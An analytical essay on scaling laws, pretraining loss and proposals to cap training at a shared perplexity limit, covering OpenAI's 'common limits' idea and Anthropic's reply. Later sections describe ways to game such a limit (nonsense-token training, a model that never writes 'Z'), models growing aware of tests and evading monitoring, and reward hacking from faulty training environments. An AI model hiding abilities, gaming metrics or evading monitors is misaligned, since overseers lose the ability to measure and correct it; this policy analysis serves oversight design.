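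This is the clearest case here of expected returns changing how a company used its compute, but the explanation comes from people outside the company. The tenfold saving is estimated from limited data and varies with the benchmark. Epoch's dollar figures are also illustrative, and it suggests elsewhere in the analysis that GPT-4.5 may have cost nearly as much as xAI's Grok 4, at around $500 million.

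In Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 team says that data now limits the best models it can produce, and that compute no longer does. It estimates that people learn from about 100,000 times less data than language models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* instead blames a shortage of compute. It says companies could not scale up pretraining and still have enough chips for experiments and for running their models, and that they lacked enough chips in one place. The two explanations are compatible, because data can limit the best model a company could train with all its chips, while compute limits how many things the company can do at once. But new data centres would fix only the compute shortage.

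### Behemoth

Meta began postponing the release of Llama 4 Behemoth after announcing the model. According to *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch* (Crouse, 2025), the model has 288 billion active parameters, and Meta designed it partly to teach smaller models. Meta had called it one of the smartest language models in the world. The company moved its internal release target from April 2025 to June, and then to the autumn or later.

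Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, says Meta delayed the model because engineers were struggling to improve it significantly and staff questioned whether it was enough of an advance to justify releasing it. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025) adds that Meta feared the model would not live up to its own earlier claims about it. The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* mentions growing tensions inside the company. All three articles depend on the same Journal report and its anonymous sources, so they count as one piece of evidence. Meta did not comment, and Fortune (2025) notes that the company had never publicly committed to a release date.

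The reports on Meta's Behemoth cover its abilities but not its loss, and Meta is not known to have published a forecast of that loss. They therefore do not support citing the model as a failure of scaling, as people have done. Its loss could have matched a scaling law's prediction exactly and the model could still have disappointed everyone. Epoch AI notes that Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating the best rival models. That is a poor result for the money, but it compares Meta's recipe with those of other companies, and a scaling law for Meta's recipe could not have predicted how the others would perform.

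By the time of the delay, Meta had also spent most of the money. It still had to decide whether further training would improve the model enough to justify the extra cost, and whether to release it. Forecasts are much less reliable for the later stages of training than for pretraining, so Meta had little basis for predicting the improvement. The run still had some value after the postponement, because a model that is too expensive or unimpressive to sell can be used to train smaller ones. OpenAI had faced a similar choice with GPT-4.5 three months earlier and released the model.

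### Sora, Spud and the return to pretraining

Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's base models hardly improved for almost three years. In thezvi's reading, the company's loss figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis wrote in late 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a broadly deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o, in May 2024. GPT-4.5 came out after that, so the claim holds only if GPT-4.5 doesn't count as broadly deployed. A training run can succeed technically and match its forecast but still produce a model that the company doesn't want to deploy.

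Outsiders disagree about whether this period at OpenAI reflected a choice or a failure. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 describes a sensible move to where returns were highest, while gw considers it common knowledge that OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining and failed. Both could be partly right, since OpenAI could have chosen its course freely and still let its pretraining skills decline.

OpenAI's next base model was codenamed Spud. In March 2026, Altman told employees that its pretraining was complete and that they could expect a "very strong model" within a few weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, which relays a report by The Information. He thought the model could "really accelerate the economy". OpenAI would also close its video app, Sora, to free compute for Spud and other priorities.

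Altman was predicting the model's economic effect, not its loss, which OpenAI could measure by then. No scaling law connects loss to economic effect. But an expectation about the value of the GPT models did affect a decision, because OpenAI shut down a product partly to benefit those models.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave Kantrowitz the reasons in an April interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. OpenAI's two highest priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and it did not have enough compute even for those. Sora's models belonged to a different branch of the technology and needed their own engineering. OpenAI kept image generation because it was built on the GPT architecture, and continued the research behind Sora for use in robotics. Asked whether the company might miss something by concentrating on text models, Brockman answered "absolutely,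 yes", but said that it had to make a bet. He did not mention a fitted curve. The decision depended on confidence in better models, but also on the shortage of chips and the work of maintaining two systems.

Brockman also said that Spud contained perhaps two years' worth of research. OpenAI released it as GPT-5.5 in April 2026 (Big Technology Podcast, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats*, 2026). By then the company had closed a $122 billion funding round at an $852 billion valuation, and Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO* that "everything is riding on" Spud. The investors had committed their money before customers could try the model, though some may have seen private results.

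According to thezvi, GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, meaning that their base models predict text about equally well. Yet GPT-4.5 disappointed people in 2025, while OpenAI's prospects seemed to depend on GPT-5.5 in 2026. A forecaster who knew both losses exactly would have expected similar products. Reinforcement learning probably explains most of the difference in their reception. Some of the two years of research may also have gone into reaching that loss with a smaller or cheaper model, which the loss figure would not show.

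### The argument for investing

The case for paying for ever larger runs has four premises: loss will keep falling as compute grows, lower loss will bring new abilities, those abilities will bring revenue, and the revenue will repay the cost of the compute.

Scaling laws directly support only the first of these. The loss has kept falling over many orders of magnitude, and a company can check its own recipe with a ladder of smaller runs, as long as it has enough data. But the return on investment can fall even if the law holds perfectly. On the refit of Hoffmann's data, three successive tenfold increases in compute, starting from Chinchilla's, lower the loss by 0.053, 0.035 and 0.023. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and delivers about two thirds of the improvement, so each hundredth of a unit of loss takes about fifteen times as much compute as it did in the previous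 step.

The claim that a lower loss brings abilities has partial support. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that once performance on a task has begun to improve with scale, it tends to keep improving predictably. The report acknowledges that this method gives no forecast for tasks on which AI has made no progress, and gives the example of proving a substantial new mathematical theorem without help. AI systems were proving famous conjectures by the autumn of 2026, so this gap can make forecasts too cautious as well as too bold.

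Scaling laws don't predict whether a model's abilities will bring in revenue. In late 2025, Sutskever was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact seemed far behind. He suspected that companies, without quite meaning to, design their reinforcement learning around the tests they want to do well on. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for 100 hours. Revenue has since grown quickly. In 2026, Willison argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had found products that customers really want, citing companies' surprise at the size of their AI bills and strong rumours that Anthropic was about to have its first profitable quarter. This is good evidence that abilities bring in revenue, but it comes from customers' spending and could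 not have come from smaller training runs.

Whether the revenue covers the cost of the compute depends on timing and competition. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year, while AI companies' revenue has been growing threefold. For spending on the largest runs to grow no faster than revenue, the price of a given amount of compute would have to fall by 25% to 40% every year. On current trends, the largest models in 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025 and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Epoch thinks this investment could be justified if AI can automate a significant share of the economy's work.

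In a February 2025 essay, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If the first claim is right, each step costs ten times as much as the last, so the investment keeps paying off only if each step is also worth about ten times as much. Scaling research gives some support to the first claim. The second is a claim about the economy, and GPT-4.5 does not fit it easily, since OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering the model at a price that reflected its cost.

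An investor can doubt several of the premises and still put in money. A cluster bought for pretraining can do reinforcement learning or serve customers if the pretraining run disappoints, and Brockman says OpenAI has far more demand than it can meet. The investor may therefore lose much less from a bad forecast than the cluster cost. This holds only while demand exceeds supply, and forecasts of demand are much less certain than forecasts of a model's loss.

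### Research or scale

Sutskever's interview became the best-known argument that the strategy of scaling had run its course. He divided the field's history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a return to research "just with big computers". High-quality data for pretraining is finite, and he doubted that increasing scale a hundredfold would transform everything, though he was sure it would make a difference. He thought the deeper problem was that models generalise dramatically worse than people.

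Ilya Sutskever later clarified that scaling would continue to bring improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He has an interest in the matter because he runs Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with far less money than OpenAI or Google.

Events in 2026 weakened the stronger versions of this view. Cotra and Denain showed that the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in February. Raschka wrote that pretraining had never reached a plateau and had only become boring compared with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's next generation of models did much better still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring and solving unfamiliar environments, and beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the test's levels. This is direct evidence against the claim about generalisation, although the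 test measures how many actions a model needs in a new environment, not how much training data it needed, and people still learn from far less data.

But research as well as scale contributed to the progress in 2026. Brockman credited Spud to two years of research, and OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Sutskever's narrower claim, that scaling up the same recipe a hundredfold would not transform everything, remains untested because no company has kept the same recipe through an increase that large.

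Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training had grown so fast that tripling it would soon mean tripling the whole budget, and that such growth could not continue for much more than a year. The loss figures fit that forecast, but they would also fit better algorithms with no more compute. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of time. If OpenAI also extended its 2023 recipe's curve on that chart, the gap between the curve and the new models would show how much of the improvement came from research.

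## Forecasts as limits on how far to scale

A company that can predict how good a larger model will be can also decide beforehand where to stop scaling. It sets a limit on capability, uses its ladder of smaller training runs to estimate how much compute the recipe needs to reach that limit, and commits to pause there for tests. This commitment is easier to make before the company has paid for the run or promised the model to customers.

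The precision of such a limit depends on the accuracy of the forecast. Suppose a company's models follow the refit of Hoffmann's data, and it agrees to stop at a loss of 1.90. Its model should reach that loss at about 36 times Chinchilla's compute. If the forecast is off by up to 0.2%, the size of Marin's error for Delphi, the true stopping point lies between about 28 and 47 times Chinchilla's compute. If it is off by up to 1%, the range is 11 to 155 times. The company can measure the loss during the run, so it can avoid overshooting, but at launch it wouldn't know whether the run would reach the limit near the end, a third of the way through, or not at all. The company also has to specify which loss counts, because the loss drops further when the learning rate is lowered at the end of training.

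### What safety frameworks ask companies to forecast

Leading AI companies have published safety frameworks since 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use them to name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One such ability is helping people with only basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. To test for it, a company can have novices work through a simulation of the main steps, with and without the model.

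Early frameworks based the timing of such tests on compute. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the compute a model would have taken to train without later improvements in training methods. Loss was one way to track effective compute. Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that testing would reveal the risk before a model became dangerous. OpenAI planned tests at every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase.

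A sixfold buffer in effective compute, with tests at every fourfold increase, leaves a 1.5-fold margin. Under the refit, a 1% error in loss at Chinchilla's scale corresponds to a factor of about two in compute, so an error of that size in tracking effective compute would use up the margin. In 2024 Anthropic added informal forecasts of whether further training was likely to change the test results before the next full round of tests.

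The early policy also committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic can still use forecasts to judge whether a dangerous ability is close, but its policy no longer requires it to stop while its rivals continue.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Under the AI Act, a company must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Companies can easily predict compute because they plan it, but they have much weaker methods for predicting abilities, which they must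 do to estimate when a model will pass a risk tier.

### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki's essay of 22 November 2026 proposed limits based on the loss itself. OpenAI had tracked this measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and now published the losses of 13 models. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with some of these models. The perplexities here are calculated from the losses.

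| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | large gains in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | unknown |

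Pachocki argues that benchmarks for particular tasks soon become too easy, whereas OpenAI has used loss for years and found that models gained new abilities as it fell. His main example is mathematics, where solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring and controlling models would advance as quickly.

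Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. They would then agree on the next limit. One milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current auditing methods to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to become more aware of being tested.

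The proposal does not specify a first limit. The 0.68 to 0.70 range is where Pachocki expects new abilities, and several OpenAI employees said soon after publication that the company was not making a specific proposal. The proposal also includes no outside verifier, as the Rupture Brief notes. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A common limit would spread that cost, which OpenAI bore alone, among rivals if they trusted one another's measurements.

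Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses, which KIberblick summarises. Companies measure loss on different data. Loss does not measure what a model can do. It does not reflect improvements made after pretraining, including step-by-step reasoning. Finally, nobody knows how low the loss can go, so an apparently small improvement near the floor might be a large one. For example, reducing the loss on OpenAI's code from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23% of the reducible loss if the floor were 0.50, but 55% if it were 0.65.

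### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

How soon models reach the 0.68 to 0.70 range depends on how one reads the recent trend. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, with a break in February 2026. At the later rate of 0.156 a year, losses would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, they would take 2.7 years to reach 0.70 and 3.6 years to reach 0.68.

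The steeper line is based on few models, at most about half of the 13, and the fit leaves out an unreleased internal model. The acceleration looks too large to be random variation, but the exact ratio of seven is very uncertain.

One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR's assessment at Anthropic found faster progress there too, but its estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. These estimates do not measure the fall in loss, so the comparison is rough. Still, a similar speed-up at OpenAI would probably explain only part of a sevenfold change. Pachocki says models help researchers turn ideas into working results but do not yet drive a research programme.

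gw offers a mundane explanation for the break in METR's fit, which is that delayed human research and larger runs arrived together. The dates are consistent with this, since OpenAI's base model Spud, which Brockman said contained two years of research, appeared close to the break. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates suggest that a very large training run takes three to four months. OpenAI could therefore have fitted a larger run into the gap without any help from AI. gw criticises METR for leaving this possibility out of its report.

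The curve's shape could also be partly an artefact. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, the loss per token would have risen, hiding some of the progress since GPT-4 and making the early slope too shallow. But that change came in 2024, so it can't explain a break in 2026. Toby Ord raised two other possible causes, the test set's small size, which OpenAI admits, and recent models' training on more code, which could lower their loss on OpenAI's code more than on other text.

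If gw's account is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare compute. If AI is speeding up research instead, the steeper slope should persist and appear at other companies with similar tools. For now, the delayed research and larger runs seem the best explanation for most of the change, because there is direct evidence of both, though AI tools could also have helped to complete the work. A company setting a limit should still plan for the faster rate, because it would have only months to prepare if that rate continued.

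### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and the use of loss for forecasting, but objected to using loss as a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. By his figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, a limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored higher on Anthropic's capability index.

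Kaplan also argues that companies could make the loss look worse, with almost no downside, by changing how they train a model or format the test. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a company takes a model with a loss of 0.69 and trains it to assign a tenth of its probability to nonsense tokens. Every correct token now gets 90% of its former probability, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss. The company can report a loss of about 0.795 and stay well above a limit of 0.70. The model is still just as capable, because the company can exclude the nonsense tokens whenever it uses the model.

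His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to get the reward in ways its developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic says it has thousands of training environments (the tasks and scoring programs used at this stage) and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is credible because the company is admitting its own fault. It shows that badly designed reinforcement learning is risky, but not that more reinforcement learning is riskier than more pretraining.

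Kaplan proposes tracking loss alongside three other measures: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would accompany chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal for a waiting period after a company trains a new model. Kaplan also suggests using both evaluators inside the companies and independent testers, and thinks scrutiny by regulators might deter manipulation.

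These measures are closer to the dangers than loss is, but companies can't check them as early. A company can forecast a model's loss before training starts, but it may learn how well the model evades monitoring only once the model exists. So if Kaplan's measures replaced a loss limit, they would mostly control what a company does with a finished model, including whether the model helps to build the next one.

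Anthropic's index of overall ability is also private. It uses item response theory, which estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so that models can get comparable scores without taking all the same tests. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe Anthropic's use of the index in its safety evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the notes *Epoch AI*, the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. An outside verifier would need access to those benchmarks to check the scores, just as it would need access to a company's code to check its loss.

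### Comparing losses across companies

Two companies' losses per token are not comparable, even on the same text, if the companies divide it into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This spreads the total difficulty of predicting a text over more tokens, which lowers the loss per token and makes an Anthropic model look closer to a limit than it is.

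The usual correction is to convert the loss to bits per byte:

bits per byte = loss/(ln 2 × average bytes per token).

Dividing a natural logarithm by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits. A byte is a fixed unit of stored text, so its size doesn't depend on the tokenizer. In this invented example, two companies test their models on the same file of one million bytes.

| | Company X | Company Y |
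|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Tokens in the file | 250,000 | 312,500 |
| Loss per token | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Total loss for the file | 190,000 | 218,750 |
| Bits per byte | 0.274 | 0.316 |

Y has reached a limit of 0.70 per token and X has not, although X's model predicts the file better. To match X's model, Y would have to reach 0.61 per token. If the limit was set for X's tokens, the equivalent limit for Y is 0.56.

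Several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy. The arithmetic is easy, but both companies must first measure the same text, and each currently uses its own code. Kaplan accepts that only the slopes of the published curves are comparable. Comparing slopes also needs care, because a fall of 0.10 per token for X equals a fall of 0.08 for Y. It is safer to compare how much each company's progress sped up relative to its own past, because a constant difference in units then cancels out.

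If companies measured loss on the same test text, their models would still differ in training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model recipes from different years with public datasets from different years. They compared the resulting models on benchmarks because they did not consider loss on one fixed text a fair comparison between models trained on different data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If data matters nearly as much at leading companies, a lower loss may partly reflect training text that resembles the test text.

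Testing on several kinds of text reduces this problem. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open models on three collections of web text, code and other material that dated from after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three collections were strongly correlated, and the main result changed little whichever one Ivanov used, though individual datasets agreed less well. The agreement between collections weakens Ord's objection about code, but open models may not have shifted towards code as sharply as OpenAI's. An independent body could do the same, collecting new text for each test and keeping it from the companies until they had finished training.

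### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov mainly wanted to measure how much models improve when their pretraining does not. The study covered 19 reasoning models, released over 18 months, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for the tokenizer. At a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of that pace would remain if loss stayed fixed, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%.

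In the Epoch AI trend that Ivanov cites, the leading companies' best score rose by 16.6 points a year. If the result carried over to those companies, a limit would slow progress to about 8.6 points a year, still faster than the 6 points a year of models without reasoning training. Ivanov describes halving the rate of progress as the most a limit could achieve, since companies would move researchers and chips from pretraining to unrestricted stages. The sample is small, and nobody has observed how companies behave under such a limit.

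The AI Futures Project, a research group that favours slowing AI development, still supports the idea. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine a simple version in which companies don't train any model to a lower pre-training loss for at least a few months. They conclude that this would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow AI development. They think existing base models may already be strong enough to be trained into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems without breaking the limit.

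Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would keep finding better algorithms during a pause, and that a company that broke the agreement, or waited for it to end, could apply them all at once. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months. At that rate, two years of unused ideas would make the next run eight times as efficient. Someone could also steal the ideas. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms as well. They argue that a temporary delay can still be worthwhile if the extra time for safety work matters more than faster progress afterwards.

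Larsen and colleagues illustrate how a company could manipulate perplexity with the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, but could otherwise be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, and could briefly retrain a suspicious model to recover abilities its developers had hidden. They would find it harder to judge an unusual tokenizer, or a model trained to predict several tokens at once, because a company might have good reasons for either. In reply to a similar complaint, Davidmanheim says that, barring deliberate sabotage, the loss of a base model is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

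Another option is to limit compute. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers this to a loss limit and argues that any useful pause has to restrict AI research as well as the largest training runs. A METR employee quoted by thezvi has the opposite preference, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A company could keep its largest run below a fixed number of FLOP and still train a much better model each year. A loss limit would restrict that improvement, but a limit on all of a company's compute would also slow the experiments that lead to it. The choice depends on whether the aim is to limit the next model or to slow the research behind several future ones.

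### Nobody predicted where the abilities would fall

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss scale. The public record supports this. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss, but no known forecast from 2023 tied groundbreaking mathematics to a loss of 0.76. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact in his list, and he admits he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

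Reinforcement learning strengthens the objection. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but very different abilities, so an ability doesn't correspond to a fixed loss. If companies improve post-training, mathematics that once needed a base model with a loss of 0.76 may become possible at 0.80. A limit based on the present list could then stop scaling only after the ability has appeared.

A limit can be useful even when no one knows which ability comes next. A company can agree to stop and test at a loss of 0.72 because it expects surprises below that level, much as Anthropic planned tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Larsen and colleagues want to slow down now in any case, so they don't see ignorance about what lies ahead as a reason to wait. But anyone who treats losses above a limit as safe needs evidence that dangerous abilities appear only below it, and the loss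 curve does not provide that evidence. OpenAI could start collecting it by recording, before it trains a model to a loss of 0.70, which abilities it expects at that level and how likely each one is.
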